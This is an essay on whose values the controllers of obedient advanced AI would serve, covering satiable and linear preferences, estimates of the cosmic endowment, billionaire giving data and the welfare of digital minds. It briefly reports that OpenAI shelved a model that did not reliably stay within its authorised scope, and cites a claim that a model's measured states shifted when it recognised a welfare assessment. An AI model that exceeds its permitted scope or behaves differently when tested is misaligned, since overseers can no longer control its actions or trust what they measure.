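# Whose values the controllers of advanced AI would serve, and how those differ from their self-interest

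## Who controls AI, what they want, and what there is to divide

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want, and most of their work concerns whether this can be done at all. If it can, whether anyone besides the owner gains from an obedient AI depends on what the owner asks for. For example, a landlord with four hundred flats might ask his AI system to raise his income from them as far as the law allows. The system would then find every fee he may charge and every tenant who would rather pay more than move. It would be working as intended, but the tenants would be worse off.

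This is a familiar problem with one landlord. It becomes larger if AI systems come to do most of the world's work, because the wishes they carry out could then determine how a civilisation uses all the resources it can reach. An AI controller here means any person or group whose wishes advanced AI systems carry out, whether as developer, owner, ruler or buyer. What would AI controllers want beyond their own comfort and status? If they wanted nothing else, would the resources still be put to good use?

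Recent progress has made this less remote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI, in "Research acceleration" (September 2026), set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Obedience is lagging behind. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had held back a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports").

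### Self-interest, values and the impartial good

A controller's self-interest is what he wants for himself and those close to him, such as comfort, long life, status and possessions. His values cover everything he would spend resources on, including his self-interest but also his religion or politics and any concern he has for strangers. The impartial good is what is good when everyone's interests count equally. Philosophers disagree about what that is (a classical utilitarian would want the universe full of happy beings, but many others would not), but on any account a controller can want something else.

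People can want things that go against their self-interest, and those things can help or harm others. A woman might give half her fortune to buy mosquito nets for children she will never meet. A ruler might spend money and soldiers on persecuting a minority, even though leaving it in peace would make him richer and safer. A purely selfish ruler would leave that minority alone, so a controller of AI who looks beyond his own interests is not automatically better than one who doesn't.

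Values can also change through reflection, which means thinking them through with more time, knowledge and argument. After reflection, the ruler might give up his hatred, or he might find better reasons for it. How much such changes matter depends partly on lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions stay in force for a very long time and nobody can in practice change them.

### Alignment and moral achievement

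Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that people in the field conflate getting AI systems to try to do what people want with getting them to bring about what is morally best. He predicts that, whatever terms are used, an obedient AI will to a first approximation make its owner richer, and that people will spend this wealth on themselves, their families and their friends. As evidence, he cites the budget of a typical American household in 2019, in which voluntary gifts and charity made up 3.1 per cent of spending.

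Barnett thinks developers could build benevolent systems instead, but that few people would buy them. Customers would want AI to serve them, just as someone who hires a worker wants the work done for himself and not for humanity at large. Barnett also doesn't expect moral norms to solve this problem. An obedient AI may keep the law and follow ordinary morality, but both come from the same people whose wishes are in question. For example, most people eat meat, many of them uneasily, and neither law nor custom stops them. He concludes that the moral value of solving alignment is uncertain and might be negative, though he allows that AI systems that escaped human control could have even worse preferences.

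One reply concerns the meaning of "AI alignment". At least one early definition used it for the whole project of making the arrival of advanced AI go well, and some people would like to keep that sense, partly to remind AI companies that they owe the world more than obedient products. Barnett answers that usage has moved away from it. The large companies now seem to call a system aligned if it does what its users want while respecting moral norms and declining to produce harmful material. He is probably right about usage, and keeping the older definition wouldn't change his prediction anyway, since someone would still have to ask whether what the controllers want is worth having.

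This question remains even after the usual technical ones are answered. Engineers ask whether the goal they wrote down captures what they meant, and whether the trained system pursues that goal. The answer to both could be yes for the landlord's system.

The prediction itself seems to me the weaker part only in its evidence, and the weakness is one of scale.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts of power, and that all the galaxies humanity could ever affect emit about 4 × 10^46 watts of starlight, more than 10^33 times as much. No survey of household spending covers anything close to that range of resources. People don't pursue their self-interest very thoroughly either. Hardly anyone donates to ageing research, though few things would serve a selfish person better, so present budgets may reflect habit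 as much as settled values. Some of Barnett's critics worry less about selfishness than about error, since a controller could mean well but be badly wrong about morality, or could use up the resources in a contest over who gets them.

### Wants that level off and wants that do not

Much of the disagreement is about how much people value extra resources as they gain more. With a satiable preference, each extra unit is worth less than the last, until more adds almost nothing. With a linear preference, twice the resources are always worth twice as much.

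Suppose an owner cares about both her own comfort and a cause. She scores her comfort at 100 × x/(x + 1) points when she spends x units on it, where 100 points is the most comfortable she could be. She scores the cause at one point for every hundred units she spends on it.

| Units spent | Points from comfort (satiable) | Points from the cause (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 0.1 |
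| 100 | 99.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999 | 10,000 |

She does not care much about the cause. Her first unit of comfort is worth five thousand times as much to her as the first unit she gives away. But once she has spent 99 units on comfort, another would add slightly less than the hundredth of a point she gets from giving a unit to the cause, so she gives the rest to the cause. She never spends more than 99 units on comfort, however rich she is, so she gives away about 90% if she has 1,000 units and about 99.99% if she has a million.

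The example assumes that the value of comfort levels off, which Barnett doubts, and it applies whatever the cause is. A linear preference need not be kind. Someone might want as many copies of himself as possible, or as many heretics punished as possible, and by the same arithmetic either preference would use up a large fortune. Moral preferences can also be satiable. A person who wants nobody to go hungry has no further use for resources once everybody has enough to eat.

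### The size of the cosmic endowment

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the event horizon. Most of the galaxies in deep-field photographs already lie past it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Ord calls the region inside this horizon the affectable universe and gives its radius as 16.5 billion light years.

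Published counts of the galaxies available to divide differ by a factor of about five. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how small a share humanity might keep if AI systems took the rest, gives about 4 billion. Other writers use a figure of 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way.

The lower figure comes from *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated that about six hours of the Sun's output, captured by enough solar collectors, would power the launch of self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They calculated how far a probe would coast after a single launch as the expansion of space slowed it. At half the speed of light it could reach 116 million galaxies, at 80 per cent 762 million, and at 99 per cent 4.13 billion. They counted only "bright" galaxies and assumed there were 170 billion of them in the observable universe.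 *A Map of the Universe* gives the same total for galaxies brighter than L*, a standard brightness roughly equal to that of a large galaxy like our own.

Ord's figure is 20 billion galaxies. He uses the limit set by the speed of light and takes the density of galaxies from *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8 and its Implications* (Conselice et al., 2016), which includes galaxies down to a million times the mass of the Sun. This gives 17.5 billion, which Ord rounds up to reflect the uncertainty.

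Ord's count is higher partly because his sphere has nearly twice the volume of Armstrong and Sandberg's, whose fastest probes get about 13.3 billion light years out. His density is also a little more than twice theirs, because he includes fainter galaxies. Rounding accounts for the rest of the gap. Neither count is a mistake, but the number of galaxies is a poor measure of resources. Conselice and colleagues found that lowering their mass limit tenfold would multiply the count by about seven, while adding only very small galaxies.

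"Twenty billion Milky Ways" is a loose description, because in Ord's table the affectable universe is about a billion times as bright as the Milky Way, so his average galaxy is much dimmer than ours. He estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. If the Milky Way has 250 billion stars, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, that is equivalent to between 4 billion and 400 billion Milky Ways. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives a lower figure of about 4 × 10^20 stars.

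We know less about what a civilisation could do with the matter than about how much of it there is. Ord notes that 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be useless. But a civilisation could get much more energy from matter than stars release. Stars radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, while dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) estimated that at least 10^58 human lives would be possible, most of them lived by digital minds, which run on computers and may have experiences that matter morally. This estimate counts digital lives as human lives, though such minds might be very unlike ours.

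Two assumptions could affect how much there is to divide by more than any of this. The first is the standard cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that his limits may not hold without it, and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) still makes the same assumption with the same warning. The second is that no other civilisation gets there first. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* applies the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that favours theories with more observers, and finds that other civilisations would already have colonised 95 per cent of the reachable universe. But the rule is controversial, and the remaining 5 per cent would still be a billion galaxies by Ord's count.

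Controllers could spend a few centuries reflecting on what to do with the reachable universe and lose almost none of it, provided that no rival acted in the meantime. Ord calculates that about three galaxies slip out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume, and that a delay of a million years would put about one part in 5,000 out of reach.

An equal division among 8 billion people would give each person half a galaxy on the lower count and two and a half on the higher. Control could also fall to one person, or to several power-holders, the people who share control over how resources are used. Several power-holders would have options that a single owner lacks. Each might care slightly that no mind anywhere is tortured, not enough to spend resources on it alone, but enough to contribute if the others did. Such an outcome is called a moral public good. Two power-holders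 might also make a moral trade, an exchange that makes the world better according to both their moral views. For example, one might keep cruel farming out of his galaxies in return for the other leaving some of hers wild.

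## One owner of more than a person can consume

Suppose one person owns the whole cosmic endowment and has AI systems that do whatever he asks. He cares a great deal about his own comfort and very slightly about everyone else. Several writers on the long-term future expect him to do strangers a lot of good anyway, because his selfish wants would be satisfied long before his resources ran out. Barnett doubts this. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, takes a position in between. They think most resources would go to whichever of the owner's wants weakens most slowly as it is satisfied, but that this want need not be a kind one.

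### How a slight concern for others could get nearly everything

The woman who divided her units between comfort and a cause was one case of a general result, which needs only a little calculus. Call what the sole owner spends on himself c, what he spends on others y, and everything he has R, so that c + y = R. Suppose he values any way of dividing R at

ln(c) + e·y

Here ln(c), the natural logarithm of c, stands for his comfort. Each doubling of c adds about 0.69 to it, so going from one thousand to two thousand pleases him as much as going from one million to two million. The weight e (not the constant 2.718) is what he gets from each unit he gives to others, and it stays the same or rises however much he gives.

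Another unit spent on himself adds about 1/c, the slope of the logarithm, while a unit given away adds e. He therefore spends on himself until 1/c falls to e, at c = 1/e, and gives the rest to others. If e is one millionth and R is one trillion, he keeps one million units and gives away the other 999,999,000,000, or 99.9999 per cent.

The answer no longer depends on R, so a larger fortune changes only what other people get. But if the same man had only half a million units, he would keep them all, and anyone who studied his accounts would call him a perfect egoist.

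The value of e is a poor measure of generosity because it depends on the units and is hard to picture. Its inverse, 1/e, is easier to picture because it is the level of personal spending at which he would as soon give the next unit away as spend it on himself. The optimistic argument depends on the cosmic endowment exceeding any threshold a human being is likely to have.

The same result holds for any curve of selfish value whose slope keeps falling towards zero, not just the logarithm. If e is above zero, the slope must drop below e at some level of personal spending, beyond which the owner does better by giving. The share he keeps then shrinks towards zero as R grows. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the slope falls. In the table below, e stays at one millionth and only the slope varies.

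| Value of one more unit spent on himself | Most he would keep | Share given away out of 10^12 | Share given away out of 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/c² | 1,000 | 99.9999999% | almost all |
| 1/c | 1 million | 99.9999% | almost all |
| 1/√c | 10^12 | none | almost all |
| 1/c^(1/4) | 10^24 | none | 99.9999% |
| 1/c^(1/10) | 10^60 | none | none |

With a slope of 1/√c, the owner of a trillion units gives nothing away, though he would give away nearly all of a much larger fortune. If the slope falls only with the tenth root of c, he wants 10^60 units for himself. So selfish wants have to fade fast enough to run out within the fortune in question. How fast they fade at that scale is an empirical question about people that calculation can't answer.

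### Selfish wants that never fade

If his self-interest is instead linear, with a·c in place of ln(c), there is no longer a stopping point. He keeps everything if a is larger than e, and if e is larger he gives everything away, including what he needs to stay alive. This suggests that nobody's self-interest is linear all the way down to zero consumption.

A more realistic owner has selfish wants of both kinds. Say he values comfort at ln(c), each unit spent on monuments to himself at two millionths, and each unit for others at one millionth as before. He spends 500,000 units on comfort. Beyond that, he values a unit spent on monuments more than one spent on comfort or on others, so the remaining 999,999,500,000 units go on monuments. Other people get nothing, though he cares about them as much as the man who gave away 99.9999 per cent.

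His taste for monuments could be far too weak to show at ordinary incomes, and so could the concern for others on which the optimists rely. They say that a faint linear want, invisible today, will determine how a person uses almost all his resources once he is comfortable. If that is right, the same reasoning applies to every faint linear want he has, and the strongest will determine how he uses them, whether or not it is concern for others.

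According to Forethought, selfish wants could coherently be linear. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 identical blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. Someone else might collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or want ever more shrines to his own image while knowing that they benefit nobody.

Length of life seems the most natural of these, because almost everyone wants more of it and it consumes energy. One participant in the debate asked what a Californian would do with tens of thousands of stars that he couldn't do with two or three, and was told that he could live thousands of times longer. But a person can wish not to die without valuing every extra year equally. If the owner values each year just 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless life is worth only 100 times its first year to him, and the first thousand years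 contain more than 99.99 per cent of that value. Even an owner who doesn't discount later years may want only a limited number of them. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 possible lives comes to 10^60 years if each life lasts a century. An owner content with 10^30 years, some of them lived in parallel, would use one part in 10^30 of that.

It is unclear whether a person's self-interest extends to a copy of himself he will never meet, and even less clear whether he gains anything from the thousandth identical copy. Some people would surely say they benefit from such copies, perhaps including those who already want many descendants or a universe full of people like themselves.

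The desire for rank is harder to classify. A sole owner has nobody to outrank, so suppose two owners have a trillion units each and compete over galaxy-scale art installations, an example from Forethought. If each values every extra unit of lead over the other more than a unit given to strangers, both will spend everything on the installations and end up level, leaving nothing for strangers.

Each owner may instead want a share of the glory. Suppose his score, from zero to one, is his share of their combined spending. When both have spent c, another unit adds 1/(4c) to his score. With e at one millionth, both stop at 250,000 units and give the rest away. Competition for status can therefore use up everything or almost nothing, depending on whether rivals care about the absolute gap or the proportion, and the yacht market doesn't show which they care about.

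### What the remainder is for

In the optimistic calculation, the owner spends y on "others", but the algebra is the same if y goes to temples or to one nation's glory. Forethought stresses that as spending grows, the desire to spend more on an ideology can weaken as slowly as the desire to spend more on altruism, or not at all.

Present-day philanthropy shows how wide the category is. Fortune (2025), citing the research firm Altrata, reports that billionaires have donated about $90 billion to educational or medical causes since 2015. Much of this has no doubt done good, but a donor who endows his old university isn't counting everyone's interests equally. Conservation is more contentious. Most people would call it altruism, but someone worried about wild animal suffering might see little good in preserving more wilderness. Figures for charitable giving are therefore closer to an upper limit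 on impartial giving than to a measure of it.

The owner of a galaxy could fully satisfy some charitable wants, such as the relief of poverty, with a tiny fraction of his resources. What he would do with the rest depends on whether he has any altruistic want that grows with the resources available, such as a wish for as many happy lives as possible. Barnett points out that few people show any sign of wanting that. They have children because they want a family, and population grows as a by-product.

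There is some reason to hope that altruists are overrepresented among people with linear wants. Wants on a cosmic scale are very unusual today, and Forethought thinks altruistically minded people are unusually likely to have them. But great wealth would turn everyone's attention to whichever of their own wants fades most slowly, and reflection with the help of advanced AI could give many more people linear wants. Given these considerations, Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear wants as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the relevant kind, then one in a hundred people with linear wants would be, which isn't very encouraging for anyone who must rely on a single owner.

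### What rich people give away now

If the satiation argument is right, the share an owner gives away should climb steeply with wealth once he passes his threshold, because he gives away everything he gains beyond it. People can check this today. Someone who gives 6 per cent of an income of 100 million keeps 94 million. If his income doubles and he still wants only 94 million for himself, he gives 53 per cent. At ten times the original income, he gives more than 90 per cent.

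The typical American household in Barnett's figures devoted 3.1 per cent of its spending to gifts and charity. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. Forethought also reports very little correlation between wealth and the proportion that people spend on charity, and says the correlation may even be negative within rich countries.

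Forbes magazine measures giving differently, dividing the lifetime gifts of each of the 400 richest Americans by the sum of those gifts and the person's present net worth. Its Bosnian edition, Forbes BiH, published the 2026 results in *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva*. Graphic Online reprinted the 2025 article, and ThinkAdvisor (2023) covered an earlier list.

| Forbes 400 list | Share of wealth given in their lifetimes | Members who had given under 5% |
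|---|---|---|
| 2023 | under 6% | two thirds |
| 2024 | 5% | |
| 2025 | 4.6% | 74% |
| 2026 | 4.4% | almost 80% |

These percentages are shares of wealth built up over decades, so they don't compare directly with the 6 per cent of annual income, and the trend matters more. In the year to the 2026 list, the group's wealth rose by $1.4 trillion, or 21 per cent, while its lifetime giving rose by $47 billion to at least $366 billion, about three cents for every dollar gained. The proportion given fell from 4.6 per cent. It would have risen to about a fifth if members had kept the amount they held for themselves fixed and given away the rest, as the formula requires above the threshold.

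One year is a poor test, because share prices can rise by a fifth in months, a foundation needs time to find projects to fund, and the list gains and loses members each year. But the pattern looks much the same over a longer period. The 50 largest American donors on the Chronicle of Philanthropy's annual list gave $22.5 billion in 2001, adjusted for inflation. The 50 donors on the 2019 list gave about $3 billion less, although the largest fortunes had grown enormously in between.

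Forbes probably misses some giving, because it counts money only once it reaches working charities and leaves out money still held in foundations or only pledged. Fortune reports that the hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman has given about $1.36 billion out of a fortune of $8.31 billion to an organisation he runs with his wife, and much of that may not count toward the Forbes score until the organisation spends it. Some members also give in ways that leave no public record. The true level could therefore be well above 4.4 per cent, but these gaps would have to be growing very quickly to hide a share that was rising as the formula requires.

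A small change to the formula fits the figures better. Suppose that the pleasure of giving fades as quickly as the pleasure of comfort, so that the owner values a division at

ln(c) + a·ln(y)

One more unit for himself is worth 1/c, and one more for others is worth a/y. He makes these equal by setting y = a·c, so he gives away the same proportion, a/(1 + a), however rich he is. If a is 0.064, that proportion is 6 per cent. People who tithe behave like this, as do people who give whatever their social circle considers decent. If people behave this way at every scale, a sole owner of Ord's 20 billion galaxies would give away 1.2 billion of them.

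That reading wrongly assumes that billionaires spend on themselves everything they don't give away, but nobody could consume a trillion dollars of share gains. One of Barnett's critics observes that billionaires consume a much smaller part of their income than other people do, and in that sense their comfort does seem to level off. The money they neither consume nor give away stays in their companies and portfolios. Some keep it because they enjoy control or a high rank among the wealthy, which is a selfish want that hasn't faded. Others are keeping it for their children or plan to give it away later.

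The Giving Pledge, a public promise to give most of one's wealth to charity in life or by will, offers some evidence on whether wealthy people who promise to give later do so. Fortune (2025) reports that 256 individuals, couples and families have signed it. Of the 22 American signatories who have died, eight had met the pledge before death, and only Chuck Feeney gave away his whole fortune while alive. Among those who signed in 2010 and are still living, one couple, Laura and John Arnold, has given away half of its wealth. This weak record is relevant to similar pledges by founders of AI companies. Still, eight out of 22 is far more than one would expect if none of them had meant to keep the pledge.

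Barnett doesn't think giving at death is much evidence of altruism, since people have no selfish use for money after they die. This goes a little too far, because they could have left it to their families or spent it on a memorial to themselves. But his point does affect what one can infer about AI controllers. Today's billionaires expect to die within decades and can buy very little extra life. Many of them plan to give up their money at death, and they might never have to if medicine or digital existence removed that limit.

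### One fortune, two owners

The average of 4.4 per cent combines people who give very different shares of their wealth. On the 2026 Forbes list, more than 40 per cent of members had given less than 1 per cent, and Forbes thinks that as many as 45 had given nothing or almost nothing. George Soros has given $24.2 billion, or 74 per cent of his wealth, and has $8.6 billion left. Warren Buffett has given $72.6 billion, about a third of his. According to figures in Forbes BiH, the two account for more than a quarter of everything the 400 people on the list have given.

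The richest people don't stand out as generous. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports that 17 of the 25 largest American donors had given away more than 10 per cent of their wealth, but that Buffett was the only one of the 12 richest Americans who had. This seems to count against the satiation argument, though part of the pattern comes from selecting people by their current wealth. People who give away most of their money drop down the list, and those whose fortunes have just grown sharply have had little time to give, so the comparison would understate the generosity of very rich people even if wealth made everyone kinder.

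A cleaner test would follow people who became rich by luck. People who build huge fortunes may have wanted money more than most to begin with, so their giving is weak evidence of what wealth does to an ordinary person. Researchers could compare what lottery winners gave before and after the draw, or compare winners with losers. The results would still describe people who own houses and shares, not people who control advanced AI.

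MacKenzie Scott and Jeff Bezos, who were once married, both owe their fortunes to Amazon, which he founded and where she was an early employee. According to IBTimes UK, she gave away $7.2 billion in 2025 alone, more than Bezos has given in his life. Both could already live in comfort, so the difference in their giving must come from what else they wanted. The same kind of difference would matter in a sole owner of the cosmic endowment.

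Giving also seems to be a lasting trait of particular people. According to Fortune (2026), 16 of the 20 largest American donors of 2025 had been among the top 50 at least once in the previous five years. So if one person owned everything, his record of giving would be some guide to what he might do with it, and probably a better one than the size of his fortune.

### From billions of dollars to billions of galaxies

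Today's fortunes are tiny compared with what a single owner could have in the future. A $1 billion fortune with a 5 per cent return brings in $50 million a year, about a thousand times an ordinary household's budget. Someone who owned all the starlight in Ord's affectable universe would have more than 10^33 times the power that humanity uses now.

Over the range we can observe, the share people give away rises from about 3 per cent to about 6 per cent as income rises a thousandfold. If the share kept doubling with every further thousandfold increase, it would reach about half at 10^12 times a household's income and nearly everything at 10^15, which is still far less than the resources of one galaxy. This extrapolation is unreliable because it rests on two points measured in different ways, but a curve that levels off at 6 per cent fits them no better.

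Present behaviour can rule out low thresholds. If most people were happy to give away everything beyond $10 million a year, billionaires would already be giving away most of their income. They aren't, so either their thresholds are much higher or they have none at all, and we can't tell which from present behaviour. For example, a person who gives 6 per cent out of habit and also has a linear concern for others of 10^-15 per dollar would show no sign of that concern until his personal spending neared a quadrillion dollars a year. Given 10^18 dollars a year, he would give away about 99.9 per cent.

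Barnett observes that people today are far richer than their ancestors but give no larger a share of their income to charity. His critics answer that most people haven't yet run out of things to buy. One critic asks why less than 1 per cent of a solar system couldn't meet 99 per cent of a person's selfish desires, and says that a plausible story about what else that person would buy could change his mind.

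The history of consumption, however, gives some support to the view that selfish spending would keep growing with wealth. As people grew richer, new products gave them more to buy for themselves. A French peasant in 1023 might have thought that a country as rich as modern France would have no use for more wealth except to save foreigners from preventable disease. Forethought expects advanced technology to widen the scope for selfish spending again. If each tenfold rise in resources also made people want ten times as much for themselves, the share left over would never grow.

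But a new product has to be worth having. The peasant's descendants bought central heating, medicine and air travel, which changed their lives a great deal. It is hard to name anything that would do as much for the owner of a billion galaxies and would require more than one of them. Even if he found ways to use 10^18 times as much power on himself as all of humanity uses now, he would be using less than one part in 10^15 of what he owned. So the satiation argument is probably right about ordinary comfort at this scale, even though billionaires show little sign of satiation. Copies, extra years, monuments and collections can each absorb any amount of resources, though, and nobody alive has been rich enough to find out whether he wants them without limit.

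Some motives for giving may also disappear once one person owns everything. Philanthropists today get gratitude, tax relief and a better reputation, and some may give mainly for those reasons. A person who owned everything would pay no tax and need nobody's good opinion. He might still enjoy being thought generous, and generosity would cost him little, but he could just as well have his AI systems build an audience that admires him whatever he does. On the other hand, he would not have to wonder, as donors do today, whether other rich people will contribute their share.

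In a 2024 exchange with Barnett, a critic estimated from billionaires' behaviour that they devote perhaps 10 per cent of their income to altruism, and suggested that 10 to 20 per cent of cosmic resources might be well spent under human control. Barnett replied that someone with 90 per cent selfish values is still primarily selfish, and that the harm from the selfish part might outweigh the good from the rest. The critic's figure for billionaires is higher than Forethought's 6 per cent, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty about what counts as altruism.

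For a single owner, however, 10 to 20 per cent is an odd forecast. He would spend about that much on others if he kept giving by habit, as in the formula with two logarithms. If he instead spends everything beyond his own comfort on his strongest linear want, nearly all of his wealth goes to one purpose. The critic's range could then only be the probability that this purpose is a good one, which leaves at least an 80 per cent chance that it is not.

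## Selfish spending and the minds it would create

An owner who spends 90 per cent of the cosmic endowment on himself will need other systems to build his monuments, keep him company and run his affairs. If those systems have experiences, they will vastly outnumber him, and his spending could go well or badly for them even if he never thinks about them.

### The butcher, the brewer and the baker

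There is an old reason to expect selfish spending to go well. Adam Smith observed that people owe their dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker rather than to their kindness. Hardly anyone in history has worked to enrich humanity as a whole, yet humanity is far richer than it was a few centuries ago, because two people can often both gain by trading or working together. Forethought identifies two assumptions under which self-interest could lead to a near-best future in the same way.

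The first assumption is that only the total welfare of everyone who exists matters. The second is that people can recognize a good experience as good by having it, so having one makes them more likely to believe it is good. If so, selfish people who tried many experiences would tend to come to want the same kind, and would spend their resources on having as much of it as possible. If only the total matters, it makes no difference who has these experiences, so an owner who used a billion galaxies to produce his own bliss would do as much good as one who used them to produce the same amount of bliss in strangers.

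Without the second assumption, selfish people may never find out what is best for them, or may not want it when they do. Even if pleasure were the only thing that makes a life go well, people might refuse to turn themselves into machines for producing it. An owner who prefers collecting galaxies to bliss would leave almost all the possible welfare unrealised. He would have no reason to create good lives for anyone else, and he might create servants with bad lives if he found them useful.

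Without the first assumption, he could find the best experiences and still make the world worse. Some egalitarians think that making a well-off person better off can be bad because it increases inequality, and it is hard to imagine a more unequal world than one with a single blissful owner. A wild planet might also be valuable without being good for anybody, and he would have no selfish reason to leave it alone.

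Even together, the two assumptions may not be enough. The best experiences might be so foreign to us, as a bat's are, that nobody could have them and remain human. A selfish owner wouldn't pay for them, since someone else would be having them. Forethought sees some merit in the two assumptions but thinks nobody should be confident in either. The second looks especially doubtful, since plenty of people who have enjoyed an intense pleasure, such as a drug high, don't want to devote their lives to it.

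Smith's example also leaves out the butcher's cattle. The baker's customers share in the gains because they have money to offer and can go to another baker. The cattle have no money and can't leave, so they haven't shared in the gains from the growth of the meat trade. A digital mind that belonged to its employer would be in much the same position.

### Workers, companions and machines that feel nothing

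In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, what the first digital minds might be like. For most questions about the minds themselves, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040.

The median respondent expected companies to produce 65 per cent of the digital minds that exist ten years after the first, and expected only 10 per cent of these minds to have the job of talking with people. One reason was that a customer may want only one companion, whereas an economy can use a great deal of mental work that involves no conversation. About a third of respondents instead thought most digital minds would have social roles. The median estimate was that the minds' combined capacity for welfare would equal that of a billion humans within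 five years.

Respondents were also split on how many of these minds would be created on purpose. One large group expected almost all of them to be, another expected almost none, and the median estimate was 37 per cent. Owners who don't know that their AI systems have experiences are unlikely to consider those systems' welfare.

Respondents leaned slightly towards expecting these lives to go well, though 20 per cent expected more bad than good overall. Optimists thought makers could design minds to be happy, that happy minds might work better, and that digital minds might be able to edit their own unpleasant states. Others expected makers to care about usefulness, and foresaw monotonous work, no legal protection and painful training. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The forecasts also stop about ten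 years after the first digital mind, so they are weak evidence about how such minds would fare in a settled galaxy.

Human workers have improved their treatment partly by complaining about it. Forethought credits much past moral progress to groups that argued, protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do these things, and makers of digital minds could even design workers that never complain. In a 2025 essay comparing the treatment of AI systems with slavery, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that developers might train AI systems to consent to their work and do it enthusiastically.

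A worker of this kind might enjoy serving. People who think only welfare matters would then have little to object to, though others would still see something wrong with making a being that wants only to obey. But the worker might instead suffer and never mention it, and then even an owner who wanted happy workers couldn't discover this by asking.

AI companies may already have this problem. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos found it to be the "most psychologically settled" model the company had trained. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts such findings. In a later assessment, measurements of a model's internal states showed it becoming markedly happier once it realised the welfare team was asking. He takes this as a sign that models are learning to do well on these tests.

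The owner's workforce might instead be automation that experiences nothing. Building his monuments would then harm nobody, and his companions would only seem to like him. Some owners wouldn't accept that, since a man who wants admirers may want their admiration to be sincere. Several of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected demand for systems with real feelings, especially as companions.

### Why self-interest has little reason to make happy beings

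Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2013 that resources spent deliberately on doing good create many times as much value as resources spent selfishly. He suspected that altruists would account for most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. His argument assumed that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, and he admitted that this part of his argument was vague.

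Christiano reasoned that altruists should do at least as much good per unit of resources as selfish people, because they could always copy the selfish people if that did more good. He gave two reasons to expect the gap to be large. Selfish people want a world that is good for themselves, so they have no reason to create as many new people as they could, and Christiano regards large populations as a huge source of value. They also have little reason to give each new generation minds that enjoy life. The future might contain mostly unfeeling automation, or minds that crave survival and never feel joy, and self-interest wouldn't lead such minds to make themselves happier. He found it implausible that some law of nature makes productive beings always happy, though things would turn out better if one did.

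The history of family size somewhat supports his first reason. The US fertility rate dropped below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. Forethought estimates that the country would now have over a billion people if that had never happened. Parents grew richer and chose smaller families, presumably because this suited them. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, could consider that choice an enormous loss.

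Altruists with 1 per cent of the resources would create most of the value only if a unit of resources spent selfishly created less than 1/99 as much value as a unit spent well. This is plausible if selfish owners build monuments that nobody enjoys, but less plausible if an owner spends his galaxies on enlarging his own mind. Caviola and Saad, citing work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom among others, describe "super-beneficiaries", beings with a far greater capacity for welfare than any human. A digital mind might become one by feeling more intensely, running faster or adding hardware. A selfish owner who turned himself into one might create welfare almost as efficiently as an altruist, and altruists would then need more than Christiano's 1 per cent to create most of the value.

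### What makes a digital mind's interests count

Philosophers call a being a moral patient if its interests matter for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient and a teddy bear isn't, but philosophers disagree about why.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, holds that consciousness gives a being moral status. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, he argues that a system with conscious thoughts but no feelings could still matter, perhaps as much as a human. David Papineau replies that the concept of consciousness is too loose to settle which nonhumans count. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, assumes that a moral patient must be sentient, meaning capable of good and bad experiences. He suggests that researchers ask whether anything could feel good or bad to an AI system, which he considers more tractable than asking whether the system is conscious.

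Others think a being can matter without any experiences. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* places Shulman among those who hold that preferences, desires and goals can be enough. One reader objects that the whole point of altruism may be that consciousness matters. *Artificial Persons* (2026) also argues that the debate about sentience has obscured a more direct route to moral status for AI systems. If this is right, the owner could wrong his unfeeling automation by frustrating what it wants. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent that a computer could have welfare without experience, though many admitted they had hardly thought about the question.

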